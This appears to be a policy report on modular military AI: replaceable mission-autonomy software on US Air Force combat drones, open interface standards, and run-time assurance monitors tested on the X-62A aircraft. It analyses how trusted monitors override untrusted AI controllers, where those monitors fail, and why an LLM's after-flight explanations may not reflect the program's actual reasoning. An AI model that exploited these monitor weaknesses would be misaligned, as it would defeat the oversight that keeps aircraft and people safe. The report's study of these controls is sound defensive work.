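| Time between replacements | Replacements needed to recover $50 million | Years until recovery |
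|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 | 3 |
| 4 years | 4 | 16 |
| 8 years | 5 | 40 |

The interface would barely pay for itself within a destroyer's 40-year life if replacements came every eight years, but would do so in three years if they came annually. However, the saving on each new AI model would probably be smaller than on a new computer. These figures are invented, but they show that a programme could easily do a rough version of the analysis that GAO found missing.

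Some modules will never be replaced. Officials on a weather satellite programme, for example, decided against a modular open systems approach (MOSA) because upgrading a satellite after launch would cost too much. Pentagon engineers replied, fairly, that other programmes could reuse its components. But the satellite programme would then be paying for a benefit to other programmes, so someone with authority over all of them has to decide.

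A modular platform can also be heavier or slower to respond than one whose parts are designed around each other. Separate boxes need their own casings, connectors and cooling, which add weight, and passing messages between programs takes time. Opening only the key interfaces, as the submarine sonar programme did, keeps most of the performance, but designers must then predict which parts will change.

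Standards also become outdated. Their owner can publish new versions and write adapters for older components, but each adapter adds software to pay for and test. Britain's Ministry of Defence owns Pyramid, an architecture for aircraft mission software, and publishes it for companies to use. Pyramid divides the software into reusable components by responsibility and lets developers choose the computers it runs on. This should help it outlast several generations of hardware, although it is too new for anyone to have confirmed this in service.

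Programme officials told GAO that publishing an interface may help an attacker find weaknesses. US law allows the Pentagon to share interface details only with authorised recipients, who may not pass them on without permission. This reduces the risk, but each additional supplier is another company an attacker could break into.

Modular designs can also make responsibility unclear. If a ship's camera and recognition model come from different companies and the ship misses a vessel in fog, each company may blame the other. With a single contractor, the navy knows who is responsible. A modular programme needs an integrator responsible for making the whole system work, as the submarine sonar programme had. It also needs a recorder at the interface to show what the camera sent and what the model returned.

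### What the law does for oversight

The statute mainly helps the government replace components. It requires designers to plan for adding and removing them, and it gives the government some of the information and rights a new supplier needs. It does much less to help the government audit or constrain a component.

The MOSA sections do not require a supplier to deliver a trained model for inspection or to provide its training data, test results or operating logs. The verification in the definition checks whether an interface follows a standard or is properly described, so a recognition model could pass it and still label ferries as warships. The acquisition strategy must also explain how the programme will manage the configuration of the whole system. This could help an auditor establish which model was aboard on a given day, but would reveal little about how it behaved. Other laws require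 operational testing of major weapons, but the MOSA sections do not entitle a later auditor to the evidence from those tests.

The rules also don't require an independent limit on what a component can do. A navy could comply with them while sending a sealed model's labels straight to the weapons display. A contract that forbade anyone to inspect the model would not necessarily break the rules, as long as the interface was open.

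A programme office could still use the law to support oversight. The 2021 act requires the office to identify the platform's modules, the information they should exchange and which of them should communicate by default. The office could list an audit logger and a safety monitor among those modules and specify that the logger receives all of the AI component's inputs and outputs. A component counts as a module under the act if it can run by itself, can be separated from other components and recombined with them, and has its own line in the contract. If the logger and the monitor each had a contract line, they could come from companies other than the AI supplier, and the navy could keep both when it replaced the model.

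## Exchangeable autonomy software on the US Air Force's combat drones

The US Air Force is applying the modular approach to the AI on a new type of drone, the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). These uncrewed jets will accompany crewed fighters and carry out strikes, reconnaissance and jamming with little direction from the pilots. The Air Force buys the aircraft under one set of contracts and the AI that directs their missions under another, so that it can replace the AI and keep the aircraft. In February 2026, a prototype used two companies' software during a single flight.

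### Separate contracts for the aircraft and the software

In April 2024 the Air Force chose General Atomics and Anduril to build and test prototypes of its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs). The losing bidders stayed in a pool of more than 20 companies that could compete for later work, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force exercises two Collaborative Combat Aircraft option awards*. On 17 June 2026 General Atomics and Anduril both won production contracts, for a combined 150 or more drones by the end of the decade. The price is classified, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* reports that officials put it at less than about $30 million each, a third of the price of an F-35. The Air Force eventually wants around 1,000 CCAs of various types.

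The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* names six suppliers of mission autonomy, the software that decides how a drone carries out its assigned task: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. Each holds a six-year contract that lets it compete for orders. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI also received money for a six-month development phase. The Air Force will then keep one or two of these three for another six months and choose a primary supplier by summer 2027. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones* (2026), it can still order licences from any of the six after that, and it plans a large fly-off at the three-year point to decide whether to stay with the winner.

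Anduril's place among the three suggests that the competition is open to latecomers. In February, the Air Force was not considering Anduril's Lattice software for the first batch of drones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*. Four months later, it was paying Anduril to develop mission software for those drones.

But Anduril also builds one of the two aircraft. According to slides in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), the aircraft's manufacturer integrates the mission software, so Anduril may have to fit a rival's product to its own drone. In the submarine sonar programme, Lockheed Martin installed the finished system but had no say in choosing the algorithms. Similarly, the Air Force chooses the drones' software, but a manufacturer could still affect a rival's results by how quickly it fixes integration faults. There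 is no sign that Anduril has done this, and its engineers helped to get Shield AI's software flying. The Air Force could protect itself by keeping its own record of these faults and how long each took to fix.

### Flight autonomy and mission autonomy

Each drone has two layers of software. The manufacturer supplies the flight autonomy, which keeps the aircraft flying safely. The mission autonomy sits above it and is "essentially the pilot in the seat", according to the commander of the Air Force's experimental CCA unit, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*. If a person orders the drone to take off, the mission autonomy passes the order to the flight autonomy, which performs the take-off.

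A patrol would need messages in both directions. This is a simplified illustration:

| Sender | Receiver | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter pilot | Mission autonomy | Patrol this area and report any aircraft |
| Mission autonomy | Flight autonomy | Fly to this point at 9,000 metres |
| Flight autonomy | Mission autonomy | Position, speed, remaining fuel and any faults |
| Mission autonomy | Fighter pilot | Two aircraft found, probably hostile |

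The flight autonomy turns "fly to this point" into movements of the engine and control surfaces. It uses data on the drone's weight and handling, whatever the purpose of the flight. The mission autonomy requires data on how far and how tightly the drone can turn, but not on how to move its control surfaces, so one mission program can fly very different aircraft. Shield AI's program, Hivemind, has flown target drones, a larger General Atomics drone and an uncrewed version of the Lakota helicopter, according to The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI's Hivemind and Anduril's Lattice AIs* (2026).

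The two layers also have to be separate inside the drone's computers. If they shared a processor without protection, a mission program stuck in a long calculation could delay the flight controls. In 2025 slides on a related architecture, the Air Force promises "strong isolation" between flight-critical and mission components. For older aircraft, *A Systematic Approach to Digital Transformation* (Louden, 2024) shows an isolator between the new mission equipment and the existing flight-safety systems.

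The flight layer can also have faults. In April 2026 a General Atomics prototype crashed shortly after takeoff in California. The company traced the accident to the autopilot, which had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, and flights resumed in May with corrected software. After changing the flight layer, engineers have to check that every mission program they might load still works with it. With two aircraft and three funded suppliers, there are already six combinations to test, and each new version of either layer adds more.

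### What the public architecture contains

The layers connect according to the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), which the government owns. The Air Force published it on 28 July 2026, together with a related architecture for sensors and other mission equipment (Smith 2026, *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy*). Louden explains that a reference architecture, which is a set of rules for designers, fixes the requirements and the points where standards meet, that a programme office adapts it to a particular aircraft, and that suppliers design their own products to fit. In the 2025 slides, A-GRA covers the mission autonomy's connections to the flight autonomy and to command and control, the system through which people direct the drones.

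The messages come from a wider standard, the Universal Command and Control Interface (UCI). The autonomy, platform and weapons architectures all draw on it, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Universal Command & Control Interface (UCI)*. UCI defines command messages, such as an order to a sensor, data messages, such as a report of what the sensor found, and the order in which systems exchange them. Version 2.5 came out in January 2026.

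The U.S. Air Force's *Universal Command and Control (C2) Interface (UCI) Standard* (2026) does not prescribe the hardware, the operating system, the encoding of messages or the means of sending them, and programmes can adopt only the messages they need. This flexibility should help the standard survive several generations of computers, but two products that use UCI may still fail to connect until engineers settle the details it leaves open. If a programme leaves out a message that reports how certain the software is about a target, an auditor may not later find that information in the message traffic.

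The Air Force describes UCI as a "living standard" that stays compatible with earlier versions where possible. A recorder fitted in 2028 might therefore be unable to read some messages in 2045, so the Air Force will need to keep old versions of the standard as well as old logs. Congress's 2021 act partly addresses this by requiring the Pentagon to maintain repositories of interface documents. The Defense Standardization Program's *Modular System Interface (MSI) Repositories* lists an Air Force library for its standards and reference architectures.

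How finely the architecture divides the software also matters. The related architecture for mission equipment incorporates an older standard with "units of replaceability", the hardware subsystems and software services that engineers can exchange separately, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Agile Mission Suite Government Reference Architecture (AMS GRA)*. The public overview page for A-GRA describes the Air Force exchanging the autonomy software as a whole. Suppose a supplier's program flies well but confuses tankers with bombers. If target recognition is a separate unit, officials can replace that part. Otherwise, they have to either wait for the supplier to fix it or replace the whole program, including the parts that work. However, a finer division would cost more.

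The U.S. Air Force's overview page, *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, presents the architecture as a way to field software quickly, avoid vendor lock and reduce costs. In May 2026, the page did not mention logging, independent monitoring, human authorisation or conformance tests. The Air Force requires all six suppliers to comply with A-GRA continuously, and the UCI documents include "compliance expectations", but neither the contract announcement nor the overview pages explain how anyone checks compliance.

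The full specification may include requirements that the overview omits, and it may well cover some kinds of monitoring. FLYING's *Air Force Taps Merlin to Refine Aircraft Autonomy* reports that one company, Merlin Labs, was contributing ways for an aircraft to detect faults and recover from them. Rules on human authorisation could also be in weapons policy or in the requirements for a particular drone. A buyer who wants these protections should check the specification and the contract, because "A-GRA compliant" alone does not establish that a product has them.

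A standard set of messages would make a recorder easier to build, since the same one could work with every supplier's software. The recorder would show, for example, that the mission autonomy reported a hostile aircraft and then sent the drone towards it. But it could miss the radar or camera data needed to check that report, because that data may not travel in the standard messages.

### The flights of 2026

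Collins Aerospace's Sidekick was the first of the competing mission programs to fly a CCA. On 12 February, General Atomics announced that Sidekick had flown its YFQ-42A prototype. An operator on the ground sent commands directly to the drone, which carried them out for more than four hours.

Anduril's YFQ-44A flew with two autonomy programs on 24 February. According to Anduril, the drone took off and flew itself to a set point, where Shield AI's Hivemind took over and completed a series of tests. The drone then switched to Anduril's Lattice, which completed the same tests before the drone flew back and landed.

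Other aircraft have also switched between autonomy programs. The Aviationist reports that General Atomics' MQ-20 had already switched between Hivemind and a government-owned program. In one respect that was a better test than Anduril's, because neither program came from the aircraft's manufacturer. Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ test aircraft has flown patrol and target-engagement manoeuvres under Hivemind and then returned to Northrop's own software.

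The tests became more demanding during the year. In September the Air Force was preparing to try the drones in the Emerald Flag exercise, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force Prepares To Put Its CCAs To The Test*. In November, Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, reported that several CCAs had flown together under Hivemind and carried out tactics for fighting other aircraft beyond visual range.

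New software is harder to test when drones fly in formation, because each drone relies on predictions of what the others will do. If the Air Force loads new software on only one of four drones, the other three may mispredict its movements. Testers would have to try groups running different software as well as each program alone, or the Air Force would have to update every drone in a group together.

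### What an exchange in flight proves

The February flight is good evidence that the interface works. The same flight software could carry out commands from two different companies' programs, and the drone stayed under control during the switch between them. The Littoral Combat Ship had standard connections for years before some of the equipment for them was ready, whereas the CCA programme had at least two working alternatives before it ordered its first production aircraft.

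The tests are weak evidence of either program's quality. Shield AI described its tests as covering updates during a mission and "initial operational behaviors". The commander of the experimental unit compared this stage to teaching a student pilot, who must first stay in the assigned space and avoid other aircraft. A program that passes these tests might still choose the wrong target in combat. Giving both programs the same tests was a sensible way to compare them, but the companies' statements that both completed the tests do not show how well each did. The commander also noted that the competing systems were not equal.

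The exchange also took place between two sets of tests, when there was probably little to hand over. In the middle of a real mission, the second program would need the first one's current orders, its data on the aircraft it was tracking and any restrictions from the pilot. If the pilot had told Hivemind not to approach a particular friendly aircraft, and that instruction stayed inside Hivemind, Lattice could start without it. USS John S. McCain lost a continuous rudder correction in much the same way when its steering moved to another station. The safest arrangement is to keep orders and restrictions in software outside both programs, and to have the new program confirm them before it takes control.

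The exchange succeeded without requiring anyone to inspect the software. But exchangeable software does make one kind of audit easier. Because all the suppliers use the same interface, the Air Force could run their programs on the same recorded data, as the Navy did with sonar algorithms, and look closely at the cases where their outputs differ. This comparison would miss any mistakes that all the programs share.

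The flight also suggests a possible fallback. Anduril's drone first flew in October 2025 with the company's own flight software, months before it carried Hivemind, so the flight autonomy might be able to bring the drone home if officials lose confidence in a mission program. That would be enough in peacetime, but during a battle a commander might prefer to keep using the suspect program, because a drone that can only fly home can't help in the fight. A second, tested program aboard would give the commander a better option, if the computers have room for it.

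### How long a change takes

Published times for changing the software range from months to hours because they describe different tasks. Before the February flight, Anduril and Shield AI worked together for several months, running many simulations and tests with the drone's real hardware. Anduril called the integration a "significant technical endeavor" but said A-GRA had made it fast. Ben Bradley, a retired Air Force pilot at Shield AI, said fitting Hivemind to a new aircraft takes weeks.

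In August 2025, Colonel John Dayton, who leads the Air Force's work on autonomy architectures, said that exchanging a human-machine interface had once taken four months and now took less than five hours (Taylor, 2025, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says*). He was describing work "in the lab", and the figure concerned the operator's controls and displays, not the AI that flies the mission.

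These times appear to cover only the technical work of connecting the software. If testing, approval and crew training took another three months, cutting the connection time from four months to five hours would shorten the whole change from seven months to about three, a worthwhile saving. Any further saving would have to come from the testing, and officials in a hurry might be tempted to skip some of it. A new operator interface, like the McCain's, particularly needs testing with crews.

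Before the June contracts, the Air Force also saved time by flying each competing program on only one of the two CCA types. Bradley said Hivemind had to work on both in simulation, but there was not enough time to flight-test it on both. This is reasonable for a prototype, but the Air Force should not treat a flight on one aircraft as proof that the program is ready for the other, since simulators can be wrong about how a drone handles or what its sensors detect.

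### Safe flight and the wrong target

The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures* states that the two architectures released in July separate mission systems from safety-critical ones, which allows rapid updates to mission software "without impacting airworthiness". The 2025 slides claimed only that A-GRA "minimizes" the effects on airworthiness.

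The reasoning behind both versions is sound. If a change to the patrol tactics cannot alter the flight controls, engineers do not have to repeat every test of those controls. Without this separation, each new AI model could cause the kind of certification problem that grounded the Chinooks.

The earlier wording is still easier to defend, because the mission autonomy determines where the drone goes. It could command a normal turn towards another aircraft, or continue a patrol until the drone has too little fuel to get home. The flight autonomy can prevent such accidents only if it has the information and authority to reject the command. Avoiding other aircraft was one of the first things the experimental unit wanted to check in the mission programs, which suggests that flight safety depends partly on them. After an update, engineers should at least confirm that the flight autonomy still rejects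 dangerous commands.

Even a perfect separation would leave a more serious problem, which is that a drone can be airworthy, or safe to fly, and still pursue the wrong target. An updated program might mistake an airliner for a military transport and send the flight autonomy ordinary headings and speeds, all within the drone's limits. The flight autonomy would follow them correctly and bring the drone into position to attack the airliner, without failing any airworthiness test.

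Such a mistake could also spread quickly. The A-GRA overview page lists as an advantage the ability to give the whole uncrewed fleet new behaviours and tactics at the same time. Suppose 150 drones each identify 20 aircraft a day, and a new program gets one in every 1,000 wrong. The fleet would make about three mistakes on the first day. Updating ten drones first would limit the damage, but they would make only 200 identifications a day, with an 18 per cent chance of any mistake on the first day. The Air Force would have to wait 15 days for them to make 3,000 identifications, which would bring the chance of at least one mistake to 95 per cent.

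This calculation treats each mistake as independent. Copies of the same program are likely to make the same mistake about the same aircraft, so agreement among four drones may be little more reliable than the output of one. Having several suppliers would allow the Air Force to run a different supplier's program on one of the four as a check.

A limit on targets also has to work differently from a limit on flying. In run-time assurance, a separate, trusted monitor overrides an untrusted controller before the controller breaks a set limit. Engineers can give the monitor a minimum height or a maximum turn rate, but they have no equally simple rule for recognising an airliner. They could instead block any attack until a person has confirmed the target using a second sensor, as on the imagined destroyer with a sealed recognition model.

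The best place for this control may be in the command and control system. Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* (2026) reports that the Air Force is running a separate competition for that system. The Air Force could therefore keep the authorisation software when it changes the mission autonomy. But all six autonomy suppliers can bid, and a company that won both contracts would supply both the AI and the software that limits it. The government could avoid that by owning the authorisation software. The Navy, Marine Corps and Special Operations Command have agreed with the Air Force on a common baseline for key CCA components, so the design, good or bad, could spread to all four.

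### Licence fees, explanations and the suppliers that lose

The Air Force will pay the full licence fee for the mission software only if the product provides a combat capability that matches operators' needs and feedback. This gives suppliers a reason to fix the problems that operators notice, but operators are less likely to notice a rare mistake or an enemy aircraft that the software never reported. They may also prefer software that takes more risks until something goes wrong.

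The contract announcement covers fees, competition and compliance with A-GRA, but does not mention any right to inspect the models, obtain the training data or keep the logs. The contracts themselves may include such rights. If they don't, the Air Force could make part of the fee depend on the supplier granting them, so that a supplier that withholds test evidence earns less even when operators like its product.

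Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the experimental unit, hopes to question a large language model after each flight about what the autonomy did and why. This could help pilots spot behaviour that needs investigation, but the tool is still in development. A language model can also give a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the mission program reached its decision. Investigators would therefore have to check its answers against the logs and rerun the mission program on the recorded data to see whether the stated reason affects the result.

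The Air Force's ability to change suppliers also depends on losing companies staying in the business. General Dale White, who oversees the service's top programmes, says that a company eliminated from a competition can keep developing at its own expense and return later. Anduril appears to have done this successfully, but it also had an aircraft to sell. A smaller company might not spend three years improving software that nobody is buying. To keep a tested replacement available, the Air Force could buy a few licences from a second supplier each year and fly its software regularly, though this would cost more than relying on the winner.

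A six-year contract signed in June 2026 runs out in 2032, so a drone delivered in 2030 would have about two years of guaranteed access to the pool. The Air Force will need to renew the competition while it still has several suppliers to choose from, and make sure it can keep using the software already aboard if a supplier does not sign again.

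## Limits that stay while the AI changes: the X-62A test aircraft

On a combat drone, the flight software should reject a dangerous command no matter which company's mission software sent it. The US Air Force tests this kind of protection on the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 fighter that engineers can reprogram to handle like other aircraft. AI agents from several developers have flown it since December 2022. Its main safety system is much older than these agents, and engineers did not change it when they prepared the aircraft for AI.

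### An old safety system for new pilots

The Air Force Test Pilot School in California has used the aircraft for more than two decades to test experimental flight controls. A 2022 upgrade gave it more computing power and the ability to run machine-learning models, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service. The safety system, which dates from the late 1990s, monitors over 200 limits. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) lists airspeed, roll angle, the load on the airframe and how fast the control surfaces move among the things such a system may monitor.

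When the aircraft approaches a limit, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot on board. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that after a trip things "still look like they're going bad" at first, then slowly improve. He said that because of the trips, every AI flight had counted as "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

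### How run-time assurance works

The safety trips are a form of run-time assurance, in which a trusted monitor can override an untrusted controller. ASTM International, a standards body, describes the general design in F3269, its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The controller can be a program that nobody knows how to certify. A part counts as trusted if engineers have enough evidence that it works, and they need more evidence when the possible accident is more serious.

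The system repeats these steps throughout the flight:

1. The untrusted controller, which may be an AI model, issues a command.
2. A trusted input manager checks the sensor data. It removes impossible values and compares related readings with each other.
3. The monitor uses the checked data to judge whether the aircraft is getting too close to a limit.
4. If not, a switch passes the controller's command to the aircraft. Otherwise the switch passes on commands from a trusted backup, such as an automatic pull-up.
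5. Once the danger is over, the monitor can return control to the untrusted controller.

A person is the backup on the X-62A, but a person can also be the untrusted controller. F-16s already have a system for this case, which takes over from a pilot who is about to hit the ground and gives control back afterwards. The Air Force fielded it in 2014, according to Defense Daily's *USAF Test Pilot School And Lockheed Martin Collaborate On Automatic SAM Avoidance*. The system only has to predict the collision, so it works the same way whether the pilot has fainted or misread the horizon, as it would if the pilot were an AI model.

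### When the monitor has to act

The monitor must act before the aircraft reaches the limit, because recovery takes time. Suppose an aircraft must stay above 500 metres and is descending at 100 metres per second. The monitor and switch take 0.5 seconds to respond, during which the aircraft drops 50 metres. The backup then accelerates it upwards at 20 m/s². The height lost before the descent stops is the square of the descent rate divided by twice the acceleration:

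100² ÷ (2 × 20) = 250 metres

The monitor must therefore act at 500 + 50 + 250 = 800 metres. The same calculation gives about 588 metres for a descent at 50 metres per second and about 1,138 metres for one at 150 metres per second. The trigger height has to change with the descent rate, since a fixed height would be too low for a steep dive or needlessly high for a gentle one.

This calculation depends on the sensors, the aircraft and the computer, but not on how the AI works, so the navy or air force can keep the same monitor when it changes the model. The table shows how low the aircraft would go if the monitor still acted at a reading of 800 metres and one of its assumptions were wrong.

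| Wrong assumption | Lowest height |
|---|---|
| None | 500 m |
| The AI pushes the nose down during the delay, accelerating the descent at 20 m/s² | 445 m |
| The aircraft is a fifth heavier than the monitor assumes | 417 m |
| The altimeter reads 100 metres too high | 400 m |
| The response takes 1.5 seconds | 400 m |

Making the aircraft a fifth heavier lengthens its recovery by a third. To accelerate upwards at 20 m/s², the aircraft needs lift of about three times its weight, and a third of that lift only holds it up. If the aircraft is a fifth heavier, the same lift is only 2.5 times its weight, so the upward acceleration falls to about 15 m/s² and the recovery takes 333 metres instead of 250. A similar error caused the General Atomics drone crash of April 2026.

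The nose-down case matters most when the AI changes. If engineers set the trigger from how the current model flies, a more aggressive replacement could break the limit. They should instead assume the most violent command the aircraft can carry out. A new model could also cause the slow response by keeping a shared processor busy, which is one reason to reserve computing capacity for the monitor.

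An input manager could catch the altimeter error by comparing the reading with a second altimeter and a satellite position. This fails if all the readings are wrong for the same reason. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a set of recommendations published by NASA, advises that conditions that make the monitored system fail should not also disable the monitor. An AI and a monitor that both rely on one satellite receiver would not follow this advice.

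The monitor also works only if the aircraft can still recover when the AI takes control. If someone switches on the AI at 700 metres in a 100-metre-per-second descent, this backup cannot keep the aircraft above 500 metres. Hobbs and colleagues found a similar gap when they analysed the hazards of a proposed flight test in which a neural network would fly a wingman into formation. They concluded that the test needed a check that the wingman was far enough from the boundary and the other aircraft before the network took control.

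### Why the AI still needs testing

The ASTM standard could let engineers upgrade the untrusted controller after certification with little change to the approval, which is attractive for a platform that will carry many models. It also warns designers not to use a monitor to make up for a poorly designed controller. Brat and Pai go further and recommend that the monitored system still meet all its usual assurance obligations.

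A calculation supports the NASA position. Suppose a model heads for a limit once every 100 flying hours, and the monitor fails to stop it once in 10,000 attempts. If these failures are independent, the aircraft breaks a limit once in a million hours. With the same monitor and a replacement model that heads for a limit every hour, the aircraft would break one every 10,000 hours. The Air Force would therefore still need to know how often each new model needs the monitor to stop it.

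### What the flights have tested

The X-62A's first AI flights, in December 2022, are still the clearest example of one safety system being used with several AI agents. Within a few days, EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory flew different agents on the aircraft in a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme manager reported no major problems but some differences from the simulated results.

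In less than a year the programme progressed to mock dogfights against crewed F-16s, with the aircraft coming within 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) of each other. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code over 21 flights, an average of nearly 4,800 lines per flight. Britain's Chinook Mk3s, by contrast, spent years in storage because officials could not approve one version of their cockpit software. The comparison favours the X-62A because it is a single test aircraft flying in controlled airspace with a safety pilot aboard. Still, the team could not have changed the software so quickly if each version had needed full certification before it flew.

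Kohler also reports that the pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often the automatic trips acted, and 21 flights are too few to establish that any agent is safe. Each large change to the AI also weakens the evidence from earlier flights. But evidence about the safety system keeps accumulating, because the same system has been used with many different experimental programs.

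A separate set of flights tested a newer monitor directly. In September 2024 a human pilot tried to force the X-62A through limits on height, position and g-force, while a program called Guardrails tried to stop him. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe 14 tests over five flights. Guardrails doesn't switch suddenly from the pilot to the backup. It blends their commands:

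command flown = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

where λ = e^(−β*h*). Here *h* is the safety margin, and β is a positive number that engineers choose to set how late the program steps in. To find *h*, the program repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began its backup manoeuvre, a level U-turn, and takes the smallest margin along the way. At a limit, *h* is zero and λ is 1, so the backup has full control. When β*h* is 0.7, each side has about half the control. Far from any limit, the pilot has nearly all of it.

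The aircraft stayed above its floor of about 5,700 metres and inside its boundary, even when the pilot steered hard towards it. However, it exceeded the g-force limits by fractions of a g, because its response to commands was more complicated than the program's model allowed for. A wider margin could have prevented the overshoots, but they illustrate the same weakness as the weight error in the worked example, which is that the mathematical guarantee applies to a simplified aircraft that has no size and flies in still air.

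Using a hostile human pilot was a good way to test the limits, but a neural network might do things a person can't, such as switch commands faster than a person can move a stick. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a related monitor with a neural network flying a simulated X-62A towards another aircraft, but a simulation can't reveal errors in the monitor if the simulation's own model shares them.

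The AI tests of 2026 were broader. In February, Lockheed Martin announced that its agent for evading missiles had flown the X-62A through more than 100 test points. The Aviationist reports that engineers corrected the code and loaded new versions within hours. Students at the school also gave feedback on software that checks whether an agent behaves in flight as it did in simulation. This check could warn that a model is in unfamiliar conditions before the aircraft nears any limit.

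In April, AI agents used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept airborne targets 27 times in eight flights, according to *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026). A parallel programme installed an outside company's agent and tested "enhanced safety rules" intended to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by the user. The teams finished all the ground testing for both programmes within three months, according to *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler). The announcement does not report how often the new rules intervened or whether the aircraft broke any limit. It is therefore better evidence that the Air Force can add another company's agent quickly than that the new rules work.

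All these flights had a safety pilot, but most combat drones will have nobody aboard to take over. A drone's backup must therefore be automatic and work in every condition where it might be needed. Flying home may be enough after a software fault at high altitude, but not when the drone is low, damaged or close to another aircraft. The X-62A's record supports putting an independent monitor on a drone, but it is only weak evidence for any particular automatic backup.

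### Needless interventions

A cautious monitor will sometimes override an AI that was flying safely. To allow for the altimeter error, the extra weight and the nose-down command together, the monitor in the worked example would have to act at about 1,056 metres instead of 800. On an ordinary flight, with none of these present, the aircraft would level out about 256 metres above its floor. An aircraft that flies low to avoid radar might be unable to do its job with that margin.

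An intervention at the wrong moment can also be dangerous. A missile-evasion agent may dive close to the ground on purpose, and a needless pull-up could expose the aircraft to the missile. Pilots or operators who find the monitor a nuisance may want to switch it off. The ASTM standard advises designers to set an acceptable rate of false alarms in the specification. Brat and Pai add that more false alarms may be tolerable when the danger is greater.

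Blending commands reduces the disruption but doesn't remove the trade-off. Singletary and colleagues found that Guardrails became active relatively far from the floor. When the pilot kept pushing towards the limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down as the balance of control shifted. Giving the pilot less control could have reduced the motion, but they had prioritised the pilot's authority near the limit.

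Monitors can also interfere with each other. The formation test that Hobbs and colleagues analysed had three layers of protection: software to prevent collisions and boundary violations, the aircraft's existing safety trips, and the safety pilot. If the collision software ordered too sharp a turn, it could set off a safety trip and end the test. The software therefore had to work within the limits set by the safety trips. A buyer that adds a monitor in 2040 will have to test it with every monitor already aboard.

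### Which limits a simple monitor can enforce

To enforce a limit reliably, a monitor needs a precise rule, trusted data that show whether the aircraft is about to break it, and a safe alternative to the AI's command. A minimum height meets all three conditions, unlike a rule such as "attack only lawful targets".

Under the laws of war, whether an attack is lawful can depend on who is inside a vehicle, whether they are trying to surrender, and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. No sensor measures these things directly, and the last requires a judgement about values as well as facts. Engineers could give the monitor its own target-recognition model, but that model would be as hard to certify as the AI it was checking. The model might be useful as an additional check, but it should not count as a trusted monitor.

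A simple monitor can still enforce some limits on the use of weapons:

| Limit | Can a simple monitor enforce it? | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Stay above a set height or below a set speed | Yes | Whether the sensors and the model of the aircraft are accurate |
| Stay inside a boundary | Yes | Whether the boundary is current |
| Release weapons only in a set area | Yes, if the aircraft's position also limits where the weapon can land | Whether civilians are in the area |
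| Release weapons only with a person's approval | Yes | Whether that person had good information and enough time |
| Attack only lawful targets | No | Nearly everything that makes the target lawful |

These limits can prevent many unintended attacks, but they cannot make an approved attack lawful, so the commander and the person who authorises it still need reliable evidence about the target. The safe fallback when a monitor blocks an action also depends on the situation. A drone on patrol can usually withhold fire without much danger, but a ship under missile attack may be lost if its monitor blocks a defensive shot.

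Some flight rules are also hard to enforce. Hobbs and colleagues list "soft" constraints, such as staying out of another aircraft's jet wash, the turbulent air behind its engine. Crossing it briefly may be harmless, but staying in it can damage the aircraft or cause a loss of control. Hobbs and colleagues left these constraints to the safety pilot, who had to know that the software did not enforce them. Operators of a drone should have a similar list of the dangers that its monitor does not cover.

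### Who maintains the monitor

A monitor can outlast many AI models, but it will not stay correct for forty years without maintenance. The next upgrade to the X-62A will add a radar, more computing capacity and modern data links. Even if the safety trips stay the same, engineers will have to check that the limits still suit an aircraft with different equipment and perhaps a different weight. Ground-collision systems need up-to-date terrain maps, and boundaries change too. The sensors and processors that the monitor relies on will also become obsolete.

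Somebody therefore has to own the monitor and have the authority and money to update it. The Test Pilot School's research division leads management of the X-62A programme, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. The Air Force owns the aircraft, and Calspan and Lockheed Martin supported it in 2022. Lockheed has since supplied an AI agent for the aircraft, and it also built the module that connects experimental software, including Guardrails, to the flight controls. There is no sign that Lockheed's two roles have caused a problem on a closely supervised test aircraft. On an operational fleet, a buyer should avoid letting an AI supplier change the limits on its own product. The buyer should either keep the monitor under a separate contract or maintain it itself.

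The buyer can also demand stronger evidence for the monitor than for the AI. A simple monitor is ordinary software, so its developers can link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, as Brat and Pai recommend. The buyer should obtain those records, the source code and the tools for changing the code when it buys the platform.

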